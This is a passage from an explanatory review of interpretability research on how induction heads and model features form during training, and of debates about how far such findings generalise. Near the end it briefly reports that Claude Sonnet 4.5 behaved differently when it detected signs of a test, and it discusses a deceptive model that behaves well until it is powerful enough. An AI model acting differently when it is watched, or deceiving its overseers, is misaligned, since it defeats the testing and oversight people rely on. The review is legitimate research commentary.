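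Their model has one layer, four attention heads and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with 4,096 features that are easier to interpret, and calculated the direct effect of every token, position and feature on every other part of the computation. This gave about 331 million connections, which they call virtual weights, in six families. For example, one family links tokens directly to predictions and another determines attention.

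They scored the virtual weights in two ways. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. Helpfulness is how much the loss rises when they remove it. For a weight $w$ that affects only one token's logit, effectiveness is

$$\tfrac12\,w^2\,\mathbb E\big[s^2\,p(1-p)\big]$$

where $s$ is the strength of the input and $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. Suppose a weight raises a logit by 2. If the token still has a probability of only 0.1% and is wrong, removing the weight improves the loss by 0.0009 nats. If the token is right and has a probability of 50%, removing the weight costs 1.43 nats. The weight is equally large in both cases.

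The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". Yet the largest direct weight from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Other parts of the model counteract this weight, so it does little harm to the model's predictions. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the best weights from "IN".

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Loss added by removing the least effective 70% of weights | 0.01 nats |
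| Loss added by removing the least effective 85% | 0.07 nats |
| Sampled weights that help on average | 47.6% |
| Share of weights that provides 90% of the total help | 2.4% |
| Share that provides 99% | 13.6% |

The last two rows are estimates from a random sample of 7,765 weights. In every family, the most effective weights were helpful, and the best was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. But even 2.4% of 331 million is about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. Turner and colleagues think a better choice of components would give a sparser description.

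The study examines a single one-layer model after training, and the usual induction circuit needs at least two layers. Its results still affect how to interpret a formation curve based on weights. A connection such as the one from "IN" to "utions" could grow throughout training without ever reducing the loss, because it shares dimensions with useful connections. Distinguishing such connections from useful ones would require measuring effectiveness or helpfulness at each checkpoint, and helpfulness takes a lot of computation to measure even in this model.

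### What remains of the induction account

The argument about parts that depend on each other doesn't require each part to be a head. In the two-part model of a plateau, let $\theta$ be a list of weights from several heads, and let the first part's strength be $u=\mathbf c\cdot\theta$, where $\mathbf c$ has length 1. Gradient descent on the same loss gives

$$\theta'=\mathbf c\,v(1-uv),\qquad\text{so}\qquad u'=v(1-uv)$$

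This is the same equation as before, so spreading the part over more heads doesn't change the plateau or the sudden rise. The result would differ with Adam, because Adam rescales each weight separately.

Superposition adds a complication when two mechanisms use overlapping weights. If the second has strength $u_2=\mathbf c_2\cdot\theta$ and the overlap is $\rho=\mathbf c\cdot\mathbf c_2$, the first part's equation becomes

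$$u'=v(1-uv)+\rho\,v_2(1-u_2v_2)$$

Each mechanism now also changes in response to the other's errors. Suppose $\rho=0.1$ and the second mechanism forms first, raising $u_2$ by about 1 and therefore $u$ by about 0.1. If $u$ and $v$ were both 0.01 before this, $u$ is now 0.11, and $uv$ reaches 0.1 in about 1.7 units of time instead of 3.5. The first mechanism still forms abruptly, but predicting when would require knowing which other mechanisms share its weights.

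The experimental methods are harder to apply to a mechanism spread over several heads. Singh and colleagues could clamp a previous-token head because they knew what a perfect one would output. Here, an experimenter would have to clamp a feature or a combination of weights without changing what else those heads do. Kamath and colleagues did something close to this in a finished model by changing one feature only within the attention of selected heads. Doing it during training would also require features that keep their meaning from one checkpoint to the next.

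A head's training curve can be useful even if the head has several jobs, as long as the job being studied dominates. The replication that Olsson and colleagues published suggested that induction heads also have other jobs, yet researchers identified the circuit, changed when it formed and separated its stages. Both of its steps are still recognisable in Haiku.

Induction probably meets that condition more easily than most mechanisms, because one rule covers every token and constantly helps predict ordinary text. A model that must store thousands of separate associations can't rely on a single rule. To study in-context learning that fades, Singh and colleagues trained a model with 12,800 image classes, eight heads per layer and a 64-dimensional residual stream. The second-layer heads that looked up the memorised labels seemed alike when their behaviour was averaged over many examples, but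 they responded differently to individual examples, and none learned to attend to the right label perfectly. Singh and colleagues suspect, on preliminary evidence, that the heads store these associations in superposition. If so, removing any one head would slightly weaken many associations, and no head's curve would show when the model learned a particular one.

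## Features that appear gradually, and smooth curves made of small jumps

When several heads share a computation, researchers can track features through training instead of heads. A dictionary of features covers thousands of properties at once, including ones nobody has thought to test. Tracking them also gives evidence about how typical induction heads are. Induction heads form abruptly, but a language model's loss falls smoothly for most of training, so either most mechanisms form gradually, or most form abruptly and the individual jumps aren't visible in the total loss.

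### Following a feature from one checkpoint to the next

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few of them for each token. If researchers train a separate autoencoder on each checkpoint, each dictionary's features are numbered independently, so they have to match features across checkpoints, for instance by pairing those that respond to the same tokens.

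A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several checkpoints, so it needs no matching. Write $a^c$ for the activations at checkpoint $c$ on some token. The crosscoder computes a single list of feature strengths $f$ from all the checkpoints together, and then rebuilds each checkpoint's activations separately:

$$f=\sigma\Big(\sum_c W^c_{\text{enc}}\,a^c+b\Big),\qquad \hat a^c=W^c_{\text{dec}}\,f+b^c$$

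The function $\sigma$ sets small values to zero. Column $i$ of $W^c_{\text{dec}}$ gives the direction of feature $i$ at checkpoint $c$, and its length is the usual measure of how strongly the feature is present there. Training penalises long columns, so a column's length shrinks to almost zero at checkpoints where its feature doesn't help.

Both methods can make a gradual change look like one feature disappearing and another appearing. Suppose a feature responds only to "lamp" at first and later to all furniture. If a match requires a correlation of 0.5, the early and late versions count as one feature at 0.51 but as two at 0.49. A crosscoder uses the same $f$ for every checkpoint, so it may need two features for this case, one fading as the other grows.

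### When features form and fade

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, using one middle layer of each. Some features existed in the random starting weights and later faded. Most of the others began to form around update 1,000, close to when induction heads appear. Some reached full strength abruptly and others gradually. Most then lasted for the majority of the checkpoints. Features that a language model rated as more complex tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31.

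In the larger model, 230 features that respond to the previous token arose mostly between updates 1,000 and 5,000. Another 827 features, which respond when a token repeats and help predict what followed it last time, arose mostly between updates 10,000 and 100,000. This is surprisingly late, because smaller Pythia models already have strong induction heads at update 1,000. One possible explanation is that a head applies one rule to every token, while features for particular kinds of repetition keep accumulating after the head has formed. The mechanism could then form abruptly even though the features appear gradually. The late checkpoints are about 14,000 updates apart, which is too far to show whether any single feature appeared abruptly.

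In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) focused on one skill, subject-verb agreement. They trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints from Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and the multilingual BLOOM-1B. In Pythia, accuracy rose from about 50% to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, then levelled off.

Bayazit and colleagues estimated how much removing each feature would change the model's preference for the right verb at each of three checkpoints, then divided each effect by the sum of all three. At 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, a feature for the word fragment "ans" had shares of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15, while a feature for prepositions had 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. The features behind the skill kept changing long after accuracy had stopped improving, generally from specific word fragments towards grammatical categories. In BLOOM, many early features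 worked for a single language and later ones for several. Three checkpoints can show that a feature gained importance, but not how suddenly, and the researchers note that their conclusions depend on which checkpoints they chose.

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate sparse autoencoders on four layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at seven checkpoints, and matched features by the tokens they respond to. Features appeared, disappeared and reorganised about 40 times as fast in the first 1,000 updates as afterwards. About 50 features in each model, which Stecher and colleagues call carriers, persisted through most of training. In the smaller model, 37 of the 51 carriers already existed at update 1,000, as did 29 of the 49 in the larger one.

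Removing all the carriers from the smaller model raised its loss by 0.90 nats. Removing a similar number of shorter-lived features with comparable positions in the hierarchy raised it by 0.57 nats, but the difference between the two was within the margin of error. The difference was clearer in the larger model, where removing the carriers raised the loss by 0.52 nats and removing the shorter-lived features raised it by 0.14.

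The early dates are partly a consequence of the definition, because a carrier has to be present at four or more of the six checkpoints after the start and so can't first appear later than update 40,000. In the smaller model, nearly all of the damage from removing carriers came from 19 that respond to input such as encoding errors and fragments of characters. Removing the other 32, which have clearer meanings, raised the loss by 0.001 nats. These results are good evidence that some features settle early, but not that the early ones form the core of what the model has learned.

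### How much of the change comes from the dictionary

Using sparse autoencoders, Stecher and colleagues found 3,327 active features in Pythia-160M before training and 2,408 at the end. Part of the drop comes from the last layer, where the method broke down late in training. Without that layer the counts are 2,657 and 2,371, so the untrained model still has more. The number of active features is therefore a poor measure of how much a model has learned.

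He, Shen and colleagues (2026) give the clearest measure of this problem in *Learning to Read Out*. They applied the crosscoder method to weights instead of activations, using the unembedding matrix, which turns the final residual stream into logits. They took 32 checkpoints from each of three Pythia models and OLMo-2-7B, and fitted 21 dictionaries to the Pythia models, varying the size, penalty and random seed.

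| Result | How it varied with the dictionary |
|---|---|
| Share of Pythia-160M features that persist throughout | 0.5% to 82.7% |
| Share of Pythia-160M features that fade early | 6.8% to 46.1% |
| Share of Pythia-1B features that fade early | 24% with checkpoints from the start, 0.02% with checkpoints from update 256 onwards |
| Period when the Pythia matrices reorganised most | Updates 512 to 1,600 in 20 of 21 fits |

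The date of the reorganisation is therefore much more reliable than any estimate of the share of features that persist or fade. A check that doesn't use a dictionary supports the date. By update 1,000 in Pythia-160M, a simple classifier could recognise all 35 word categories tested, such as nouns for animals, from the matrix. In OLMo-2-7B, the busiest period did not stand out clearly from chance.

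Crosscoders trained on activations could be just as sensitive to their settings. An abrupt or gradual curve for one feature is more convincing if it reappears when researchers refit the dictionary, and if the effect of removing the feature follows the same curve.

### A smooth loss made of sudden steps

The main argument that induction heads are typical is that many sudden changes at different times can add up to a smooth loss. Michaud, Liu and colleagues gave it a precise form in 2023 with their quantisation model. It assumes that a language model learns a long list of separate skills, or quanta, each all at once. The share of tokens that need the $k$-th most common skill is

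$$p_k\propto k^{-(1+\alpha)}$$

and the model learns common skills first. Once it has learned $n$ of them, the excess loss, meaning the part that further skills could still remove, is the sum of the remaining shares. This sum is roughly proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. If learning a skill takes a time inversely proportional to how often it comes up, skill $k$ arrives at a time proportional to $k^{1+\alpha}$, and the excess loss falls as

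$$t^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$$

This is a smooth power law, of the kind that often fits real loss curves, even though every skill arrives in a jump.

For example, let $\alpha=1$ and let the first skill arrive at update 100. Skill $k$ then arrives at update $100k^2$. The last column shows an alternative in which no skill jumps. Each skill starts to improve immediately, and the loss it could still remove shrinks exponentially, as $e^{-t/(100k^2)}$.

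| Update | Skills learned in jumps | Excess loss left with jumps | Excess loss left with gradual learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 39% | 57% |
| 900 | 3 | 17% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 5.8% | 5.4% |
| 90,000 | 30 | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The first few jumps would be visible in the total loss. The tenth removes only 0.6% of the original excess loss, and the hundredth 0.006%, so neither would stand out from noise. If the quantisation model is right, induction heads are unusual only because copying helps on so many tokens that the jump they cause shows up in the average loss.

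But the two loss columns are almost the same after the first row, and both follow the same power law. So a smooth loss curve, however well a power law fits it, is no evidence for or against hidden jumps. Testing for them requires looking at the individual parts that the loss averages over.

### Looking for the jumps in real training

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, split the loss in two ways. They follow each token separately, and they divide every change in its loss among different directions in the space of weights. If the weights move by $\Delta\theta$, the loss on token $x$ changes by approximately

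$$\sum_b \big(b\cdot\nabla L(x)\big)\,\big(b\cdot\Delta\theta\big)$$

where each $b$ is a direction of length 1. Kangaslahti and colleagues choose directions in which the loss curves steeply, and add a correction for that curvature. For each direction, they then group the tokens whose losses changed at similar times. The idea is that one token may depend on several skills, learned at different times through different weight changes.

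The first test of POLCA used a transformer with 9 million parameters that was learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digits of the answer, but not the cases that needed a carried 1. In the best group, only 51% of tokens involved a carry, compared with 97% using POLCA's split by direction.

They then trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description, such as "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. In several groups, the loss along one direction changed suddenly while the ordinary loss on the same tokens stayed smooth.

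Because the researchers could define carrying in advance, the arithmetic result shows that averages can hide a separately learned skill. The evidence that such skills arrive suddenly is weaker. Kangaslahti and colleagues count a hidden breakthrough when a group's curve bends most sharply after the total loss has flattened. By this criterion, 36% of the arithmetic groups had one, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss. But the criterion measures how late a change comes, not how abrupt it is, because even a gradual curve has a point where it bends most.

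Sharp pieces can also cancel each other out. Any smooth curve equals itself plus a jump up and an equal jump down, so a method that splits a curve can produce jumps that have no effect on the model's predictions. In the English model, the losses of some groups moved in opposite directions along the same $b$. For each direction, the analysis also left out tokens whose loss rose, on average about half of all tokens. A larger model would be a better test, but the method needs frequent checkpoints and becomes expensive to run.

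### Jumps that come from the measurement

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo took the opposing view in 2023, arguing that many abilities improve gradually as models get larger but seem to emerge suddenly because the usual metrics give no credit for partly correct answers. Their argument was about model size, but the same arithmetic applies to training time. If an answer has ten tokens and the chance of getting each one right rises from 50% to 80% and then to 95%, the chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 0.1% to 11% and then to 60%.

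This objection doesn't account for the sudden appearance of induction heads, because their prefix-matching scores and the loss are continuous measures, and both change abruptly. It is a bigger problem for abilities that researchers have measured only by counting correct answers.

Some mechanisms also look gradual on continuous measures. Function-vector scores in Pythia rose gradually, and some of Ge and colleagues' features strengthened slowly. Neither case is conclusive, because a function-vector score averages over many prompts and a feature may combine several narrower ones. Averaging could be smoothing out small jumps in both cases, as it does in the total loss.

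Even a continuous score can give the wrong date for when a feature appears if the score depends on the model's output. He et al. tested whether Pythia-6.9B preferred "is" or "are" after phrases like "The keys to the cabinet". At update 512, a simple classifier could tell from the final residual stream whether the subject was singular or plural 93% of the time, but the model's preference was no better than chance. By update 2,000, both were at 100%. A plot of the model's answers would show a sudden gain in grammatical accuracy after the information was already available.

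Unembedding matrices from other intermediate checkpoints did no better on the same activations, so the matrix wasn't just late in this case. But its learning speed can matter. He and colleagues raised the learning rate of that matrix alone in models with 31 million parameters. They used a different test, predicting how common the next token would be. The models' outputs caught up sooner with what a classifier could read from their activations, and the final losses stayed within 0.06 nats of each other.

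### Telling the two apart for one circuit

The steepness of a rise is a poor guide to how a circuit formed. In the two-part model of a plateau, with both parts starting at 0.01, the rise from 10% to 90% takes 63% as long as the wait before it. A part that works alone rises just as fast, but after almost no wait. If the skill is rarer in the data, gradient descent lengthens the wait and the rise by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

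For a given circuit, the most informative observation would therefore be the wait and the rise on examples that need the circuit, measured continuously in a single training run. Each outcome points to a different explanation:

- If all the examples wait a long time and then improve together, the circuit probably formed abruptly.
- If each example jumps at its own time, there are many small mechanisms, as in the quantisation model, and only their average is smooth.
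- If every example starts to improve at once and continues slowly, the learning is gradual.

A long wait before a circuit forms could also mean that it depends on another circuit that forms late. Researchers could test this by supplying the other circuit during training, as in the clamping experiments, and checking whether the wait disappears.

Pythia's public checkpoints are close enough together to run this test on circuits that form late. By the ratio above, a circuit that starts forming after 30,000 updates would take about 19,000 more to finish, and Pythia has a checkpoint every 1,000. The crosscoders of Ge and colleagues include only two checkpoints from that stretch, so they would show the circuit's features before and after it forms but little of how they change in between.

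## How researchers judge the induction head as a research target

Researchers keep studying induction heads for practical reasons. Olsson and colleagues found them in models of every size with at least two layers. Researchers can measure them using only a repeated string of random tokens. They also form in models small enough to retrain many times, so researchers can change one part of the circuit and see what happens to the rest.

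Barez and colleagues use induction heads as their case study in three chapters, on features, circuits and learning dynamics. They explain that removing a head from a finished model shows that the model depends on it at that checkpoint, but not that the ability arose because the head formed. Retraining with smeared keys tests that causal link more directly because it changes how the circuit forms.

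Trott gives a theoretical reason to expect induction heads in models that nobody has examined. Their function is defined in terms of tokens, the units a language model works with, rather than human concepts. Tracking earlier sequences is also an obvious way to predict the next token. But these two features make induction heads an unusually favourable case. A circuit for a human concept such as deception may be less directly linked to the training objective.

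The discovery of induction heads also led to better state-space models, according to *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, which cites this in response to the complaint that interpretability hasn't improved AI. That is a good reason to have studied induction heads, but it doesn't show that they help predict other circuits.

### Olah on simple cases and narrow inputs

In a 2023 online thread, Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and co-author of its papers on induction heads, wrote that the team chose its two-layer model as the simplest example it could find of heads working together, "not a representative example of induction heads". The team had always expected some induction heads to match longer sequences.

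The thread began with a post arguing that one can't understand even a one-layer transformer from its weights without knowing its data. Its example has only four possible strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. No single earlier letter helps predict what follows Q, because each one appears once with T and once with F. Two heads can still solve the task. One attends to B if it is present and writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to C and writes T, or to D and writes F. The other attends to A if it is present and writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to C and writes F, or to D and writes T. So the effect of C on a head depends on which other letters compete with it for the head's attention.

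Olah accepted the example and compared it to proteins, where one that binds strongly can block another. Unlike a list of which proteins usually block which, a table of binding strengths would predict what happens in an unfamiliar mixture. Olah wants explanations that work like the table, because the aim is to know whether models will be safe on unfamiliar inputs.

Olah worries more about explanations based on a narrow set of inputs than about incomplete ones. In Anthropic's early days, Olah studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions, and soon found partial explanations. These explanations failed on the full range of training text, where the same components did other things, which were often their main function.

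Another participant asked whether this criticism also applied to induction heads, since the original account describes only part of what they do. The participant acknowledged that induction is useful on far more text than indirect object identification is. Olah moderately disagreed, saying that most induction heads mainly perform induction, though they may have other functions too. This seemed even clearer to Olah for previous-token heads. Olah had looked informally at many random examples but had not tested the claim rigorously. The participant had cited Redwood Research experiments against this view, but later agreed that the experiments probably addressed a different question.

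A Redwood researcher doubted that studying a real model on narrow inputs was any better than training a small model on those inputs and interpreting that. After skimming perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 passages of web text, the researcher thought that indirect object identification, in the exact form people study, was not central to what a language model does. Olah might even prefer the small model, because an explanation of it is more likely to be true and the uncertainty is then only about what it teaches about larger models.

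This supports the controlled experiments on how induction heads form, but leaves open how far their results apply. Olah also expects the most important attention patterns to get their own heads, and less important ones to share heads to the point that people can no longer interpret them. If that is right, induction heads are easy to study because they are important, and methods that work on them may fail on most other mechanisms.

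### Do induction heads mainly do induction?

*Some common confusion about induction heads*, written after six months of research at Redwood, argues that people use "induction head" to mean two different things. The 2021 definition describes a mechanism in a two-layer model, while the 2022 definition describes behaviour on repeated random tokens without specifying the mechanism. People often explain the mechanism and then credit it with the in-context learning that Olsson and colleagues linked to the behaviour.

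Random tokens also remove almost all the patterns a head could normally use, so a head with a more complex function may default to induction because the other patterns are missing. In GPT-2 Small, four heads score in the top 10% on both prefix matching and copying, but the scores don't distinguish their functions: two serve as induction heads in the circuit for indirect object identification, and the other two are name-movers. In a reply to a comment, the author also reports heads in the same model that depend heavily on distant context but have low induction scores.

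The objection is strong whenever a claim about a large model relies only on scores. It is weaker where researchers have traced the mechanism, as Kamath and colleagues later did for both steps of the circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The sharpest disagreement is in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a debate between Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023). One sceptic claimed that induction heads don't exist, meaning that induction doesn't explain any heads well, and said it might be less than 1% of the explanation by their preferred measure. But the sceptic also guessed that replacing the heads with code for strict induction would recover perhaps 10–20% of the loss caused by removing them, and another participant thought this estimate fitted Redwood's results.

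Scherlis's replication recovered about 65% in two-layer models, but it idealised only where the head attends and left what it copies unchanged, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict. Much of the difference could come from imperfect copying, or from the heads' behaviour when nothing repeats.

Neel Nanda, who now leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gave a more modest defence. He argued that language models could have been incomprehensible inside, and that induction heads are evidence that they aren't. Induction heads may also be evidence against the most optimistic view, that every component is clean and simple.

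### How complete an explanation has to be

Greenblatt argued that explanations of large models need to account for about 99% of their performance. Researchers commonly measure this as

$$r=\frac{L_{\text{baseline}}-L_{\text{explained}}}{L_{\text{baseline}}-L_{\text{model}}}$$

where $L_{\text{model}}$ is the model's loss, $L_{\text{explained}}$ is the loss when the explanation replaces the model, and $L_{\text{baseline}}$ is the loss of a very crude predictor. Suppose the baseline has a loss of 7 nats, a small model 2.1 and a frontier model 2.0. An explanation of the frontier model with $r=98\%$ would also have a loss of 2.1. It could leave out everything that makes the frontier model better than the small one. Greenblatt's rough estimate was that anything below 98% would reduce GPT-4 to the level of GPT-3.5.

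Even two-layer models have induction heads, so a complete account of copying could explain a large share of a frontier model's performance and still leave out the abilities that cause concern. This is a difficulty for research on induction heads, but it matters less if the aim is to learn how circuits form, since a simple circuit might form in the same way as a dangerous one.

Nanda replied that the difference between two models probably comes from a limited number of places where the better one gets the answer right, and that researchers could study those places directly. Some of the missing performance may also come from the test itself, because replacing one component disturbs the rest of the model. Nanda's best example of a well-explained component was a copy-suppression head in GPT-2 Small. The explanation recovered 77% of the head's effect, or 30–40% in a stricter version. But Nanda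 agreed that ruling out deception by listing all of a model's features would need about 99.9%.

In a comment on the debate between Greenblatt and colleagues, John Wentworth suggested the intermediate goal of finding a small set of variables that almost completely determines some other part of the model. This would be useful in large models even without a full explanation. Rohin Shah answered that people who look for circuits already try this, but can't reach 99% with a small set, even for a single behaviour. In two-layer models, the standard description reaches 99% for the previous-token head, but not for the induction head.

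### The case for studying many models

Trott mainly asks how researchers can justify applying a finding to models they haven't studied. A model depends on its architecture, starting weights and training data, and nobody knows what a representative sample of such models would be. Published models reflect commercial and research interests. Trott compares this with cognitive science, which long relied too heavily on English speakers from Western, industrialised countries.

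Individual nervous systems differ, but neurophysiologists generalise about types of cell by comparing their genes, functions, activity and connections. Trott's axes for comparing circuits follow this example. On this view, one well-studied model is not enough to generalise from, and induction heads are useful because researchers can compare them across many models.

AI safety researchers use the term "model organism" differently, to mean a model, often a weak one, in which they deliberately produce a failure such as deception to study it. Induction heads arise in ordinary training and are harmless, so they are not model organisms in this sense.

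One objection Trott considers is that generalising doesn't matter if interpretability only aims to describe particular models. Trott replies that the field does seek general claims, and that researchers would have far less work to do if findings carried over from one model to another. Another objection is that automated tools might let researchers examine every new model from scratch, but they would still need a theory to make sense of the results. A further objection is that few developers publish checkpoints or models trained from several random seeds. Trott accepts this but points out that some questions, such as which layers contain a circuit, don't require checkpoints.

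These are good arguments for replicating results, but testing more models of the same kind won't show whether a theory covers other mechanisms. Trott describes the study of previous-token attention in Pythia models as a minimum test, because researchers who can't generalise about something this simple have little hope of generalising about harder cases.

### Why developmental interpretability started here

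Developmental interpretability studies models by examining how their structure forms during training. For an early test in 2024, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues chose two kinds of small transformer in which researchers already knew that in-context learning emerges. One was a 3-million-parameter language model designed like those of Olsson and colleagues. This choice let them check whether a general method would find training stages that others had identified by looking for specific heads.

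The method tracks the local learning coefficient, $\lambda$, which measures how quickly the volume of nearby low-loss weights shrinks as the loss limit tightens. A lower value means a simpler solution. In the underlying theory, which describes Bayesian learning from $n$ examples, the preferred solution minimises approximately

$$nL+\lambda\ln n$$

where $L$ is its loss. Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one but a coefficient 5 higher. The simple solution wins until $0.01n=5\ln n$, at about 4,200 examples, and then the preference switches suddenly.

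Changes in the coefficient divided the language model's training into five stages. The model learned pairs of tokens, then longer sequences, began to form previous-token heads, completed the induction circuit, and finally settled. The coefficient unexpectedly fell while the previous-token heads were forming, and Hoogland and colleagues couldn't explain why. They also acknowledge that the theory assumes the gradient is zero at the model's current weights, which isn't generally true during training.

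It is reasonable to test a new measure on a known circuit, as this experiment does. But Barez and colleagues note that researchers have matched these changes to known events only after training, and nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition.

### The case for working on current safety problems

In late 2025, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for what they call pragmatic interpretability. As Barez and colleagues describe it, researchers should choose tasks that they can measure today and that are likely to help make future models safe, then use whatever method works, even one that doesn't look inside the model. For example, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it detected signs of a test. Researchers suppressed this by adding a vector to its activations, without fully explaining the mechanism.

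Leo Gao made the opposing case for ambitious interpretability in 2025. Partial understanding can't rule out hidden failures, so researchers should aim to explain models completely and measure their progress with increasingly strict tests. Gao accepts that current tools fall far short of this. Barez and colleagues compare these programmes with developmental interpretability and with "interpretability across time", which aims to predict and control what training produces:

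| Programme | Aim | Scalability | Expected time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Safety interventions without complete understanding | High | Short |
| Ambitious | Complete causal understanding | Low | Long |
| Developmental | Explaining how mechanisms form | Low | Long |
| Across time | Predicting and controlling future behaviour | Medium | Medium |

These ratings are judgements, not measurements. Induction heads fit the last two programmes best. They are of little use to the pragmatic one unless studying them improves a safety method.

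Even advocates of studying models' internals usually justify it by pointing to behaviour more dangerous than the copying that induction heads do. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes it could let developers block all jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and find out what dangerous knowledge a model has, goals only distantly related to induction heads.

Olah has suggested that a deceptive model, one that behaves well only until it is powerful enough not to need to, might change abruptly, much like a phase change. Researchers could vary other conditions, such as how weakly they supervise the model, to make the change happen in a less capable model where they can observe it safely. Experiments on induction heads already use this approach, altering the data or architecture to shift an abrupt change. Researchers don't know whether deception would respond similarly.

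Forecasting may not require understanding circuits, however. Barez and colleagues describe a method that fine-tunes small models on a task and predicts whether the ability will emerge in models trained with up to four times as much compute. Another method extrapolates the risk of rare harmful answers to a thousand times as many queries. A forecast based on induction heads would have to outperform such methods.

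### Disagreements about facts and about purpose

Experiments could settle several of these disputes:

- To measure how much strict induction explains, researchers could replace the heads with code in models of several sizes and test them on ordinary text, reporting attention and copying separately.
- To find out whether the unexplained remainder is a different algorithm or a side effect of the replacement, they could retrain the rest of the model around the code. Nanda supported this kind of test in principle.
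- To test whether findings carry over, they could use the theory of induction heads to predict when another circuit will form, publish the prediction before training, and compare it with a forecast based only on behaviour.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the results. Olah wants explanations that hold on unfamiliar inputs, while the post on one-layer transformers questions whether anyone can understand a model without reference to its data. Gao would accept slow progress for a chance of ruling out hidden failures, and Nanda now puts more weight on methods that people can test on real safety problems. That choice depends partly on how much time is left before models become dangerous, and partly on how much risk a researcher will accept that the work will never be useful.
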